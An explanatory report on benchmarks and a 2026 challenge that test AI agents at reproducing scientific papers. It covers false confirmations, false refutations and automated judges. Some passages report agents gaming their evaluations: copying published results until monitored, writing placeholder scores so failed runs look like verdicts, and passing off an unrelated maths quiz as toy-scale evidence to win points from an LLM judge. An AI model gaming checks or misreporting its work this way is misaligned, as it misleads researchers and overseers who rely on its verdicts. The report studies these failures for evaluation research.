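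With only 39 tasks, the top scores are also quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 91.0%. Nadgir and colleagues also tested 12 versions of Codex CLI on 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering, physics and economics. They scored between 84.2% and 100%, so the high accuracy extends beyond the fields that developers had been able to practise on.

Nadgir and colleagues examined 390 attempts on v1.1, of which 56 failed. In 24 of the failures, the agent ran out of time or gave up. An honest checker would report these attempts as inconclusive. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 had already computed the right number when it hit the 45-minute limit. Six more attempts failed because the agent couldn't install software packages.

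The 18 attempts in which the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity are the most likely to produce a false refutation. For example, GPT-5.4 computed four versions of a score correctly and then submitted the wrong one. Fourteen of the 18 attempts used CORE-Agent. The other three scaffolds together made this kind of error in 4 of 273 attempts, or about 1.5%. Most of their failures were attempts that never finished.

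When the code was broken, agents passed 95.2% of the time if they found and fixed the cause, compared with 67.8% if they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where both approaches occurred, so the difficulty of the papers probably doesn't explain it, even if agents start over more often on hard ones. A result that doesn't match is therefore weaker evidence against a paper if the agent replaced the authors' code.

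Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models five more times each and asked for a confidence rating after every task. The agents passed 93% of the tasks, but their average confidence was 32.1%. They reported lower confidence when more of their commands had failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No model's ratings separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than chance, so a user could not have relied on them to find the doubtful results.

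### How far a high score can be trusted

These results justify relying on a good combination of model and scaffold to rerun small, documented code that works. Kapoor points out that real reproductions may be harder, because the benchmark excludes slow code and asks for only a few specific results from each paper.

An agent's CORE-Bench score does not show whether the agent would notice that a paper is wrong. Suppose two checkers each score 95% on CORE-Bench and then each check 100 papers, of which 10 are wrong. If their accuracy carries over, each will falsely refute about 4 or 5 of the 90 sound papers. The first checker runs everything and catches all 10 wrong papers, so about 69% of its refutations are correct. The second copies numbers from results files whenever it can and catches none of the wrong papers, so all of its refutations are false.

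Nadgir and colleagues came closer to this situation in a small experiment on 20 papers that they had not confirmed to be reproducible. Ten were award-winning machine-learning papers and ten were from social science. Five of the researchers tried to recover one published number per paper, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. They matched the published number in 18 of 25 attempts with the agent and 15 of 25 without it. Five of the ten unassisted failures reached the three-hour limit.

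At least one attempt succeeded on 18 of the 20 papers. The agent attempted each paper at most twice, so the other two papers account for at most four of its seven failures. At least three failures were therefore on papers where another attempt recovered the number, and a checker that reported them as refutations would probably have been wrong.

The experiment provides much less evidence about false confirmations. The researchers deliberately included two social-science papers that the Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions in that field, had not been able to reproduce perfectly. All ten social-science targets matched, including those from these two papers. The chosen numbers may have come from parts of the papers that hold up, or a match may have been too easy to achieve. Nadgir and colleagues say they could not assess whether the outcomes were right because they had no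 independent correct answers.

The rule for a match was fairly lenient when results varied. If the first run missed the published number, the researchers or the agent ran the code twice more and counted a match if the number fell inside the prediction interval of the three runs. Seven of the 33 matches relied on this rule. The interval extends about five standard deviations on each side of the mean, so unstable results make it very wide. If the invented classifier reached 84%, 87% and 89%, the interval would run from about 74% to 99%. Both the published 90.0% and a claim of 95% would count as reproduced, although no run had reached either number.

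## Tests in other sciences where the right verdict was known

Neither PaperBench nor CORE-Bench can measure false confirmations of a paper, because neither includes results that people have found to be wrong. Social science has such results, because economists, political scientists and psychologists have organised large reproduction projects and published the outcomes. These projects are slow (one needed 347 researchers for 110 papers), but evaluators can compare the human verdicts with an agent's. Some of the human verdicts are negative, so the comparison can reveal both false confirmations and false refutations.

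### Papers with known errors

*REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 social-science papers that each had a public reproduction report. Ninety-two came from the 110-paper project. Many of those had reproduced well, so the researchers added 20 papers with known problems: 11 from reports by the Institute for Replication, 7 that journals had retracted, and 2 whose problems critics had documented on Twitter.

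An agent gets the paper, the authors' data and code, and a list of findings to check, five on average. It must return a score from 1 to 4, which the researchers compare with the score they assigned from the human report.

| Score | What the human report found | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main findings do not reproduce | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors, but the main findings stand | 36 |
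| 3 | Only the reporting is slightly off, for example in rounding | 8 |
| 4 | The main findings reproduce fully | 48 |

Hu and colleagues describe the set as balanced because 56 papers score 1 or 2 and 56 score 3 or 4. For false confirmations and false refutations, however, the set should be divided between 1 and 2, because a paper that scores 2 has flaws in its code but its main findings hold. An agent that gives such a paper a 4 has overlooked a coding error but has not confirmed a false result. Divided this way, the set has 20 papers whose findings fail and 92 whose findings hold.

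The researchers tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o with a budget of $4 per paper. The best of them, CORE-Agent, gave the right score to 21.4% of the papers. Guessing at random among the four scores would be right for 25%, and always answering 4 would be right for 43%. The researchers then added instructions to CORE-Agent based on the failures they had seen. The new version, REPRO-Agent, scored 36.6% of the papers correctly, still fewer than always answering 4 would.

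GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Converting the percentages back into numbers of papers shows how often each agent gave no usable score. The counts for SWE-Agent, which was designed to fix software, include scores that it saved in the wrong folder.

| Agent | Right score | Wrong score | No valid score |
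|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 23 | 45 | 44 |
| CORE-Agent | 24 | 28 | 60 |
| SWE-Agent | 12 | 10 | 90 |
| REPRO-Agent | 41 | 63 | 8 |

REPRO-Agent scored 52 more papers than CORE-Agent but got only 17 more right. Among the papers that received a score, its accuracy was lower, at 39% compared with 46%. The additional papers may have been harder, but REPRO-Agent's new instructions also told it to write down a dummy score at the start and revise it later, so that a run that broke down would still leave a score. This raises accuracy measured over all papers, because some dummy scores will be right by chance. It also makes the verdicts less useful to anyone relying on them, because a failed run now looks like a finding about the paper.

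All three original agents did significantly better on papers with a score of 4 than on the others, which suggests a lean towards confirmation. This evidence is limited because a missing score also counted as wrong.

Hu and colleagues also examined false refutations, in which an agent gave a 1 to a paper that deserved a 4. The most common cause was that the agent failed to find a file. One package contained all the required data, but two files were not in the folder where the code looked for them. AutoGPT and CORE-Agent both concluded that data were missing, without searching the rest of the package. In other cases the agent couldn't install a library. Sometimes it saw no output from Stata, a commercial statistics program that writes its error messages to a log file, and concluded that the results didn't match. The agents should have reported all these attempts as inconclusive. Only one type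 of failure was a mistake in the comparison itself. For example, CORE-Agent wrote a faulty script that classified matching results as different.

The false confirmations had more to do with skipped work. Agents that gave a 4 to a paper that deserved a 1 had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of cases.

Inspecting the code is important because rerunning it does not reveal some errors. In a study of housing discrimination, reproducers found that the code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Correcting this changed the main findings significantly. A checker that only ran the original code would presumably have recovered the published numbers and confirmed the paper.

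*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used some agents to run the code and save its output, and another to compare that output with the paper. This improved accuracy on REPRO-Bench by 21.9% relative to the strongest earlier system. While analysing the remaining failures, Zhang and colleagues found and corrected a few problems with the benchmark's labels. As with the first regrading of CORE-Bench, the search started from failures, so wrong labels that agreed with the agent's answer may remain.

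### Claims retested on new data

In the social sciences, "replication" means testing a paper's claim on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which human teams replicated findings from the social and behavioural sciences. Each team wrote down in advance what would count as success, for example a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The new data met the criterion for 20 claims and did not meet it for the other 19.

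The agents first had to search online for suitable data, which they did badly. GPT-5 found everything it needed for 3 of the 19 claims in this part of the test. For the later stages, the researchers supplied the new data, and in the main experiment they also supplied analysis code. The agent had to translate the code into Python, run it and decide whether the result met the criterion. The execution score in the table is a judge's rating of how well the agent set up and ran the analysis.

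| Model | Execution score (out of 100) | Correct verdicts (out of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 30 (76.9%) |
| o3 | 95.2 | 26 (66.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 24 (61.5%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 19 (48.7%) |

GPT-5 and o3 ran the analyses about equally well, but GPT-5 got four more verdicts right. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than a program that always answers "criterion met", which would be right on 20 of the 39 claims. With so few claims, all of these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy runs from about 62% to 87%.

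Nguyen and colleagues count inconclusive answers as wrong and report precision and recall only as averages over the two verdicts, so the direction of the errors can be only partly recovered. GPT-5's averages can't come from groups of 20 and 19 claims, but they fit groups of 21 and 18 exactly, with 7 errors in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. The averages for o3 and GPT-4o fit the same division. Most of GPT-5's errors therefore seem to have been on one kind of claim, but because the averages treat both verdicts alike, they don't show whether those claims had replicated or not.

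A wrong verdict can also come from a run with no visible fault. While translating a script into Python, one agent left out the step that loads the data, and its version crashed. The agent fixed the crash by loading "data_clean", but the original script used "data_clean_5pct". Because "data_clean" existed, the script ran without an error and led to the wrong conclusion. If it hadn't, the script would have crashed again and the agent might have noticed its mistake.

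GPT-5 agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the analysis code itself. The ratings of the agents' work depended on which model judged it. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, o3's rating for interpreting its results fell from 94.5 to 72.1. The counts of correct verdicts don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether the agent and the human team reached the same conclusion.

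A failed replication also does not show that the original paper is wrong. The new sample may be too small to detect a real effect, or the effect may not exist in the new population. With a significance threshold of 0.05, the difference between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 can decide the outcome. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent draws the same conclusion as the human team from the new data. An agent could match that conclusion and still falsely refute the original claim.

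### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data but not the code. They chose 48 papers in economics and political science that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. Because the set includes only papers classified this way, it can't reveal false confirmations, and neither can CORE-Bench. Assessors can also disagree about whether a paper is fully reproducible. Hu and colleagues gave a score of 2 to one study in the set, on public opinion about the nuclear ban treaty, because its code treated missing values for gender inconsistently.

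In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The researchers therefore had a language model describe each paper's methods without the results, and they blanked out the numbers in the paper's tables. The agent received only this description, the empty tables and the data, and had to write a program for each table to compute the missing numbers. The researchers told it not to open the paper or the original code. A program scanned the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and a language model reviewed each run. The researchers inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated those in which they found a leak. They also ran a separate check for results that the agent had typed in instead of computing.

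Another program then compared the agent's tables with the published ones cell by cell. The 222 tables contain 14,214 cells, including 5,149 regression coefficients, which estimate how one quantity changes with another. Apart from special rules for values near zero, a cell gets an A if it is within 2% of the published number, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. It gets an E if it is further off or has the wrong sign, and an F if the number is missing.

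The researchers tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Depending on the combination, between 75% and 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would give the correct sign for 68% of them. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, also got over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

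That range is generous for this task. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but the agents had the original data, so the same analysis should normally give the same number. For example, if a published coefficient is 2.5 standard errors above zero, a reproduced value only 0.6 standard errors above zero falls within the range, even though only the published value is statistically significant.

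Results for whole papers were weaker. No combination got an average grade of A or B on more than about 63% of the papers. If an evaluator had required a B for a verdict of "reproduced", even the best agent would have falsely refuted over a third of a set of sound papers. Requiring an A would have raised that to about four fifths. These averages leave out missing results, and the agents filled in only 66% to 90% of the cells. When Kohler and colleagues counted missing results as failures, a different combination ranked first on whole papers.

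On informal inspection, most of the very large differences between coefficients came from units rather than errors in the analysis, for example when a paper reported dollars and its dataset was in cents. A person would spot a factor of 100 immediately, but an automatic comparison may count it as a failed reproduction.

### Deciding who caused a mismatch

People had already reproduced these papers, so the researchers could investigate why an agent's result differed without first checking whether the paper was right. They gave this task to another agent, built on GPT-5.4. For each poorly matching result, it found the relevant lines in the authors' code and in the reproducing agent's code, described how they differed, and then traced where the difference arose.

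| Where the difference entered | Assigned source |
|---|---|
| The paper omits or contradicts what the authors' code does | Original paper |
| The paper is right, but the extracted description is not | Extraction step |
| The description is right, but the agent did something else | Agent |
| The package lacks the necessary data | Missing data |

This step traced more than three quarters of the differences to a specific source. Mismatches between a paper and its code were the largest source, followed by agent errors, which were a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents. When a difference is attributed to the original paper, it means the text doesn't describe the code accurately enough for someone to rewrite it. The paper's finding may still be correct.

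The labels behind these shares are not very reliable. People who checked 53 of the differences agreed that 49 were meaningful, but they confirmed the assigned source for only 33 of those 49, rejected it for 6, and were unsure about 10. The share of agent errors also changed when a Claude model assigned the sources.

The labels can be inconsistent, as one table from a political-science paper shows. The paper used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate variable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each replaced it with a simpler calculation. The attribution step assigned the fault to the agent in Claude's case, but to the paper in GPT-5.3 Codex's. A similar inconsistency in a checker would be serious, because the verdict can depend on whether a mismatch counts against the agent or the paper.

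### How missing details lead to false refutations

The data for one of the 48 papers use the code 200 for Democrats, but the paper's text omits this. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, and Claude Code assumed 100. In another paper, the codes A4 and A5 mean support for the Democrats, but Claude Code assumed A1 and A2. A third paper reports an F-statistic without specifying which version, and Claude Code used a software library's default instead of the paper's version. GPT-5.4 made the right choice each time and got a B on all three tables, while Claude Code got one C and two Ds.

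A checker that made the same assumptions as Claude Code might report that these papers don't reproduce. Its code would run without errors, and nothing in the paper would contradict what it had done. Such a false refutation is hard to catch by auditing the run against the paper's description, because the description omits the details the checker had to assume.

Stronger agents produce fewer mismatches of this kind because they are better at guessing the details a paper leaves open. But even a good guesser will often get at least one wrong if there are several. An agent that guesses each of three details correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all three right only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

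The same agent can also make different choices from one run to the next. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI reproduce 20 papers three times each. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the three runs. But individual coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons. The data were the same each time, so most of this variation probably came from differences in the agents' code. A checker that attempts a paper once and reports "not reproduced" could easily have reported the opposite on another attempt.

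### Twelve analyses of the same stars

An astronomy study followed the effect of such choices on a single number. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues on old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run recovered the main qualitative finding, that these metal-poor stars are concentrated towards the centre. But the runs didn't recover the reported spread of this population, about 2.70 kiloparsecs. (A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years.)

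The description did not specify three choices. The stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, but the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000, so Wang and colleagues tried three definitions of the sample. They also ran the analysis with and without the region near the plane of the galaxy, and with and without a correction to the stars' parallaxes.

A parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun. In the simplest case, the distance is

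$$d = \frac{1}{p}$$

where $d$ is in kiloparsecs and $p$ is the parallax in milliarcseconds. Distant stars have tiny parallaxes, so a small correction can matter a great deal. A measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds gives a distance of 8.0 kiloparsecs. Adding the correction of 0.02 reduces the distance to 6.9.

The three choices combine into $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ analyses. All twelve ran, with results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one gave about 2.70. A checker that ran just one of the other eleven would have had a reasonable analysis and a number that didn't match, in the worst case by 31%. "Not reproduced" would have been an accurate report of that run, but the mismatch could have come entirely from a choice that the description left open. To make a good case against the paper, the checker would also have to try the other reasonable readings or find an error in the authors'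 work.

A single match can mislead too. If the twelve results were evenly spaced, they would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart. With a tolerance of ±5%, any published value between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs would then match at least one of them. A checker that kept trying analyses until one matched would confirm a wrong number in that range as readily as the right one.

Wang and colleagues guarded against this by fixing all twelve analyses in advance and running every one before looking for a match. They already knew the published value from their earlier attempts, so only the fixed plan protected them. They still don't take the match as proof that they recovered the original reasoning, because two wrong choices can offset each other and produce the right number.

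The paper included the correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds, and the agents had read it, but they didn't recognise that it affected the later calculation until they saw the effect in the twelve results. An experienced astronomer might have found this obvious. A checker would have returned a false refutation here, so the paper and the agent would both have been partly to blame, which helps to explain why people and models disagree when they assign blame.

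The same team examined 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* and found that 11 left open at least one choice on the way to the reported result. One, for example, appears to give three different counts for the simulations in the same test. But the team warns that some of these problems may come from faulty text extraction or incomplete access to supplementary material, and an open choice doesn't always change the result much. The twelve analyses also concern only one number in one paper. The study's text still has blanks for the model names and number of runs, so it is hard to know how well other agents would have done.

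### What carries over to machine learning

The causes of error probably carry over to machine learning better than the error rates do. In any field, a checker can overlook a file, load the wrong one or guess a missing detail incorrectly. A machine-learning paper might omit the preprocessing steps or not specify whether its results come from the last version of the model or the best one. Either detail can change the result, as the parallax correction did.

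The rates depend more on the field. All three agents that Hu and colleagues tested did significantly better on packages written in R than on those in Stata. Stata was the only language in 63 of the 112 packages. Machine-learning researchers mostly use Python, which agents handle well, so failures due to the programming language are probably rarer in that field. The social-science benchmark also excluded papers that took more than two hours to reproduce, and training a model can take far longer.

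Machine learning also has sources of variation that most of these studies lack. Once someone has fixed the data and the code, an ordinary regression gives the same answer every time, while a neural network's result still varies with the seed and the hardware. If this variation is independent of the variation from unstated choices, the two combine as

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{choices}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}}$$

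where $\sigma_{\text{choices}}$ is the standard deviation across reasonable readings of the description, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation across training runs of the same code, and $n$ is the number of runs that the checker averages. Suppose that for the invented classifier from the first section these are 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. One run gives a total of 1.7 points, and averaging four runs reduces it only to about 1.55. The four runs may agree closely with each other and still all be wrong about the method, so a checker that repeats its own code with new seeds can become too confident in a false refutation.

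Trying different readings of the description would help more, but it takes a lot of compute. The astronomers could run all twelve analyses, but twelve versions of a machine-learning experiment with three seeds each would need 36 training runs, and a checker can often do only one. With a single run, the checker usually can't tell an unlucky seed from a wrong guess or a false claim. Salunkhe and colleagues had the same problem with faithful runs that landed outside their tolerance.

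If a paper's trained model is public, a checker can avoid most of this variation by evaluating that model directly. This tests whether the model achieves the reported score, but not whether the paper's training method produces such a model, though that is often what the paper claims.

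## The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge: claimed falsifications and their review

In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, agents tried to reproduce more than two thousand machine-learning papers, and people reviewed reported errors afterwards. Unlike the social-science tests, the challenge did not start from verdicts that people had already reached. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, datasets and code, organised the event with alphaXiv, a site where readers discuss papers. The event ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, with $4,000 in computing credits as the main prizes, according to its home page, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

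### Logbooks and their judge

Each participant picked a paper and had a coding agent publish a logbook, a public record of the attempt with a page for each claim. Software recorded the agent's commands, their output and their running time. The challenge kept a list of claims for each paper, usually about five, so agents working on the same paper generally tested the same statements. Hugging Face told the agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper had no code, and to run at least one scaled experiment for every empirical claim where feasible. The agents had to label anything smaller as a toy result.

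An automated judge then marked each claim as verified, falsified, toy-scale or inconclusive. An unnamed commenter, replying to a post by the second-place participant, ProCreations, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files and found that a single language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every record and had been told to grade each logbook on the evidence it contained. The judge was therefore auditing runs, as Salunkhe and colleagues' judge did, and two logbooks with different evidence could get opposite verdicts on the same claim. The balanced accuracy of 80.8% that Peng and colleagues measured for GLM-5.1 on coding sessions is only a rough guide to GLM-5.2's accuracy here.

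Most participants had little computing power. Hugging Face offered $20 in GPU credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, and the credits had run out by 17 July, two days after the challenge began. Many participants therefore had reason to pick claims they could check on a CPU, such as theorems and small simulations.

### Did the points favour confirmations or falsifications?

Under the scoring rules that Hugging Face (2026) published, a claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy-scale reproduction, and none otherwise. A definite answer therefore earned more than an inconclusive one, and the rules had no penalty for a wrong verdict.

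Suppose an agent gets 81.0% accuracy for the invented classifier, whose published accuracy is 90.0%, and can't tell whether it misread the paper. It scores nothing if it reports the claim as undecided. If it reports a falsification and the judge accepts this with probability $p$, it scores $2p$ points on average, which is more than zero whenever $p$ is. Similarly, an agent whose small run happens to agree with the paper could score two points instead of one by presenting it as a full reproduction. The scoring therefore gave participants a reason to risk both false refutations and false confirmations.

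Falsifying a claim could also take less work than confirming it. A single counterexample disproves a theorem about all cases, but no number of successful examples proves it. With an experimental claim, a careless run can easily fail to match the published number, while matching it usually requires getting most of the setup right. The judge had to decide whether a mismatch came from a careless run or a real problem with the claim.

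Participants could also update a logbook until the deadline. If the judge regraded the logbook after each update and wrongly accepted a weak falsification 10% of the time, it would have a 27% chance of accepting that falsification at least once in three independent gradings. Gradings of similar logbooks would probably be correlated, which would make this chance smaller.

Another rule let participants replace a commercial language model used as a component in a paper with an open model of a similar class. The attempt still counted as full-scale if they documented the change. This made many papers affordable to check, but it also made a mismatch harder to interpret. If a method for organising agents has a published gain of eight points but shows none with the replacement model, the published gain may still be correct for the original model. A match suggests that the method works with more than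 one model, although the exact published number remains untested.

Hugging Face added a $500 prize for the best falsification or negative result. Entrants for this prize, and for another $500 prize for the best reproduction with human involvement, had to publish the full record of the agent's session. Participants didn't need to publish it to take part or earn leaderboard points. The organisers reviewed the winning logbooks themselves. The falsification prize was for a single careful logbook, whereas the $2,000 first prize was based on total points, subject to the organisers' review.

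The commenter's recount shows how the two leading participants earned their points.

| | First on points | Second on points |
|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Claims verified | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Claims falsified | 160 | 267 |
| Toy-scale | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 18 |
| Points | 3,863 | 3,805 |

Verified claims outnumbered falsified ones by about eight to one, so scoring both equally didn't lead these participants to report mostly falsifications. Almost none of their claims were inconclusive. Each averaged about 100 claims a day over the 19 days, far more than one person could check closely. The second-placed participant had 107 more falsifications than the leader, but these didn't affect the ranking. The 58-point gap between the two came almost entirely from toy-scale and inconclusive claims.

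### Reading the totals

Abubakar Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The table converts his figures into both counts and percentages.

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 512 | 23% |
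| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap, because a paper can have one verified claim and one falsified claim. At least 26% of the papers have neither kind of claim, which is the share left over if the first and third rows have no papers in common. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing code or data and to tests at limited scale.

Abid also reports 35,908 extracted claims. That would be 16 per paper, but the two leaders' logbooks averaged between five and six claims each. The total may count the same claim once for each logbook in which it was tested, or it may include papers that nobody attempted.

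The 23% is not an estimate of how many papers are wrong. A paper falls into this group if a single claim in a single logbook fails, and papers had about three logbooks each on average. With five or so claims per logbook, that is about 16 verdicts per paper. If every claim were true and the judge wrongly marked a fraction $r$ of them as falsified, the share of papers with at least one falsified claim would be

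$$1-(1-r)^{16}$$

An error rate of only 1.6% would make this 23%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each paper received the same number of verdicts. Real errors cluster and popular papers attracted more attempts, so the error rate needed to reach 23% would be higher. Also, some of the falsifications were correct. But the calculation shows why someone has to review individual falsifications before drawing conclusions from the total.

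### What survived review

Reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications and confirmed others. Abid reports that authors contacted by the project had confirmed several falsifications and begun corrections. This is fairly strong evidence, since authors know their own work best and have little reason to admit an error they didn't make. An author's failure to reply would be much weaker evidence either way. Hugging Face froze all verdicts at the deadline, so the public board may still list a falsification that reviewers later disproved.

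One of the confirmed problems was a flawed theorem about robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when its input changes. An agent can refute such a theorem conclusively, as a simple invented example shows. Suppose a classifier computes scores $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ for two classes and picks the class with the higher score, and suppose neither score changes by more than $L$ when the input moves by one unit. The invented theorem is that if the first class leads by a margin $m$, no move smaller than $m/L$ can change the classifier's choice.

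A counterexample is $f_1(x)=1-x$ and $f_2(x)=x$, starting from $x=0$. Here $L=1$ and $m=1$, so by the theorem no move smaller than 1 should change the predicted class. But at $x=0.6$ the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier picks the second class. The proof omits the case where one score falls while the other rises. The correct limit is $m/(2L)$, or 0.5 in this example.

A reader can check this counterexample by hand without trusting the agent that found it. Experiments on ordinary inputs might never have revealed the error, because the two scores rarely approach each other at the maximum rate. An agent that reran only such experiments would have returned a false confirmation.

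A slightly different counterexample would produce a false refutation. Suppose the paper had stated the correct limit of 0.5, and an agent tried to disprove it with $f_1(x)=1-2x$ and $f_2(x)=2x$. The agent's code would correctly show that the choice has already changed at $x=0.3$, well below the limit. But these scores change by two for each unit of input, which violates the assumption that $L=1$. With $L=2$, the correct limit is 0.25 and the theorem holds. A judge that checks only whether the code ran and the choice changed below the stated limit would accept the falsification. Someone has to compare the example with the theorem's assumptions, and Abid lists identifying flawed assumptions among the tasks that still need human oversight.

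Another confirmed problem involved padding tokens. Language models often process several texts at once, and software fills the shorter ones with meaningless tokens so that all have the same length. An evaluation should ignore this padding. Suppose it doesn't, and a model gets half the real tokens right and all the padding right. A text with 20 real tokens and 80 padding tokens then scores

$$\frac{10+80}{100}=90\%$$

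while a text with 80 real tokens and 20 padding tokens scores 60%. The model is equally good on both texts, but a comparison would appear to show that it handles short texts much better.

If the paper's script contains this mistake, rerunning it reproduces the published 90% and leads to a false confirmation, much as in Hu and colleagues' housing example. An agent has to read the evaluation code and recalculate the score without padding to find the error.

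The confirmed problems also included counterexamples that appear only late in a run, which short experiments had missed. Suppose a simulation starts with an error of one millionth that grows by 0.1% per step. The error is still below three millionths after 1,000 steps, so the simulation looks stable, but the error exceeds 1 after 14,000 steps. An agent that cut the run to 1,000 steps to save money would wrongly confirm the claim that the simulation is stable.

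In another confirmed case, a paper's theory and code used different loss functions (the quantities that training tries to minimise). If a proof concerns one loss and the experiment uses another, the experiment doesn't test the theorem, even if the proof is correct and the experiment reproduces. An agent that checked each claim separately and marked each one "reproduced" would miss the problem.

Some participants looked for errors without running the paper's main experiments. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations examined six claims about HaloProbe, a method for detecting when a model that describes images mentions objects that aren't in them. ProCreations used the paper's tables, equations, captions and figures, plus two small runs on an ordinary processor. This approach can reveal contradictions, for example if the text reports a gain of twelve points and the table shows eight. The contradiction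 might be a typo, and even if the text is wrong, the method might still produce the numbers in the table. Someone would have to run HaloProbe on images to find out whether it works as well as reported.

### When two teams disagree

The commenter found 405 claims in 240 papers that had received both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. This nearly matches Abid's count of 242 papers with conflicting results. The commenter compared only claims with identical wording, so differences in the claim text can't explain the conflicts. At least one of the two verdicts on each claim must be wrong, unless the claim is too ambiguous to be true or false. Apart from such ambiguous claims, the conflicts therefore imply at least around 400 wrong verdicts. The count doesn't separate false confirmations from false refutations.

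For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, another participant's agent had obtained a "verified" verdict on the same claim. The other 125 may simply have had no second successful attempt. Two agents that agree may also both be wrong, because they might make the same mistake or use the same faulty code from the paper.

The commenter traced one conflict in detail, over a paper that Tang lists as *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*. The paper is about how fast different layers of a neural network should learn. Its Corollary 5.6 concerns a balanced point and covers values of a parameter $\alpha$ up to and including 2/3. The two participants tested different parts of that range.

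| | ProCreations | AceVikings |
|---|---|---|
| Values of $\alpha$ | 2/3 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, with a miss near the boundary at 0.66 |
| Network widths | 60 | 3 |
| Finding | The balanced point is a local maximum | The corollary holds at the first four values |
| Judge's verdict | Falsified | Verified |

ProCreations calculated the curvature at the balanced point after two training steps. It was negative at every width, meaning that the curve bends downwards on both sides of the point, so the point is a local maximum rather than a minimum. AceVikings also saw a failure at $\alpha=0.66$, but attributed it to slow convergence.

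The two sets of measurements are compatible because AceVikings' four successful tests used 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, not the disputed value of 2/3. If the calculation at 2/3 is correct and the corollary includes that value, the corollary is false as written and the "verified" verdict is a false confirmation.

If the corollary is meant to hold only in the limit of very wide networks, negative curvature at 60 finite widths might not refute it, because the curvature might shrink towards zero as the width grows. A reviewer would need to check the exact statement and how the curvature changes with width. Even if the falsification stands, excluding the endpoint might repair the corollary. A reader who saw only the word "falsified" could easily think the whole paper had failed.

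The commenter doesn't attribute this conflict to random error by the judge, because each logbook supported the verdict it received. Regrading the same logbooks would therefore probably not resolve it. It would be better to give both to one reviewer, who could see that only one of them recorded a test of the endpoint.

### A maths quiz as a test of memory use

Toy-scale results earned only one point, but even one point required some connection between the small experiment and the claim. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper that proposes processing long texts in segments. One of the paper's claims is that this reduces peak memory use about sixfold while a model reads a 128,000-token text, compared with attending to the whole text at once.

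JIghomena's experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, through a paid API. The model attempted ten problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, twice each. It solved three on the first attempt and no others on the second. The logbook's entry for the memory claim describes these results as "directionally consistent with the paper's claim at toy scale".

The experiment didn't measure memory or use the paper's method. Claude would have solved the same three problems even if processing in segments saved no memory, so the result is not evidence either way and the verdict should be "inconclusive".

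JIghomena did reach that verdict for four of the paper's six claims. One of them also concerns memory use, and the entry correctly explains that testing it requires measurements on hardware that the online interface doesn't provide. The same reasoning applies to the sixfold claim. The labels and the estimate that the logbook would earn two toy-scale points are JIghomena's, not the judge's.

JIghomena used a similar quiz, with five problems, for a paper on speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. The logbook gives an estimate of five toy-scale points. The experiment had so little to do with either paper that a participant could reuse it on almost any paper about language models. A judge that accepted it would be giving credit for the label "toy" and a plausible explanation.

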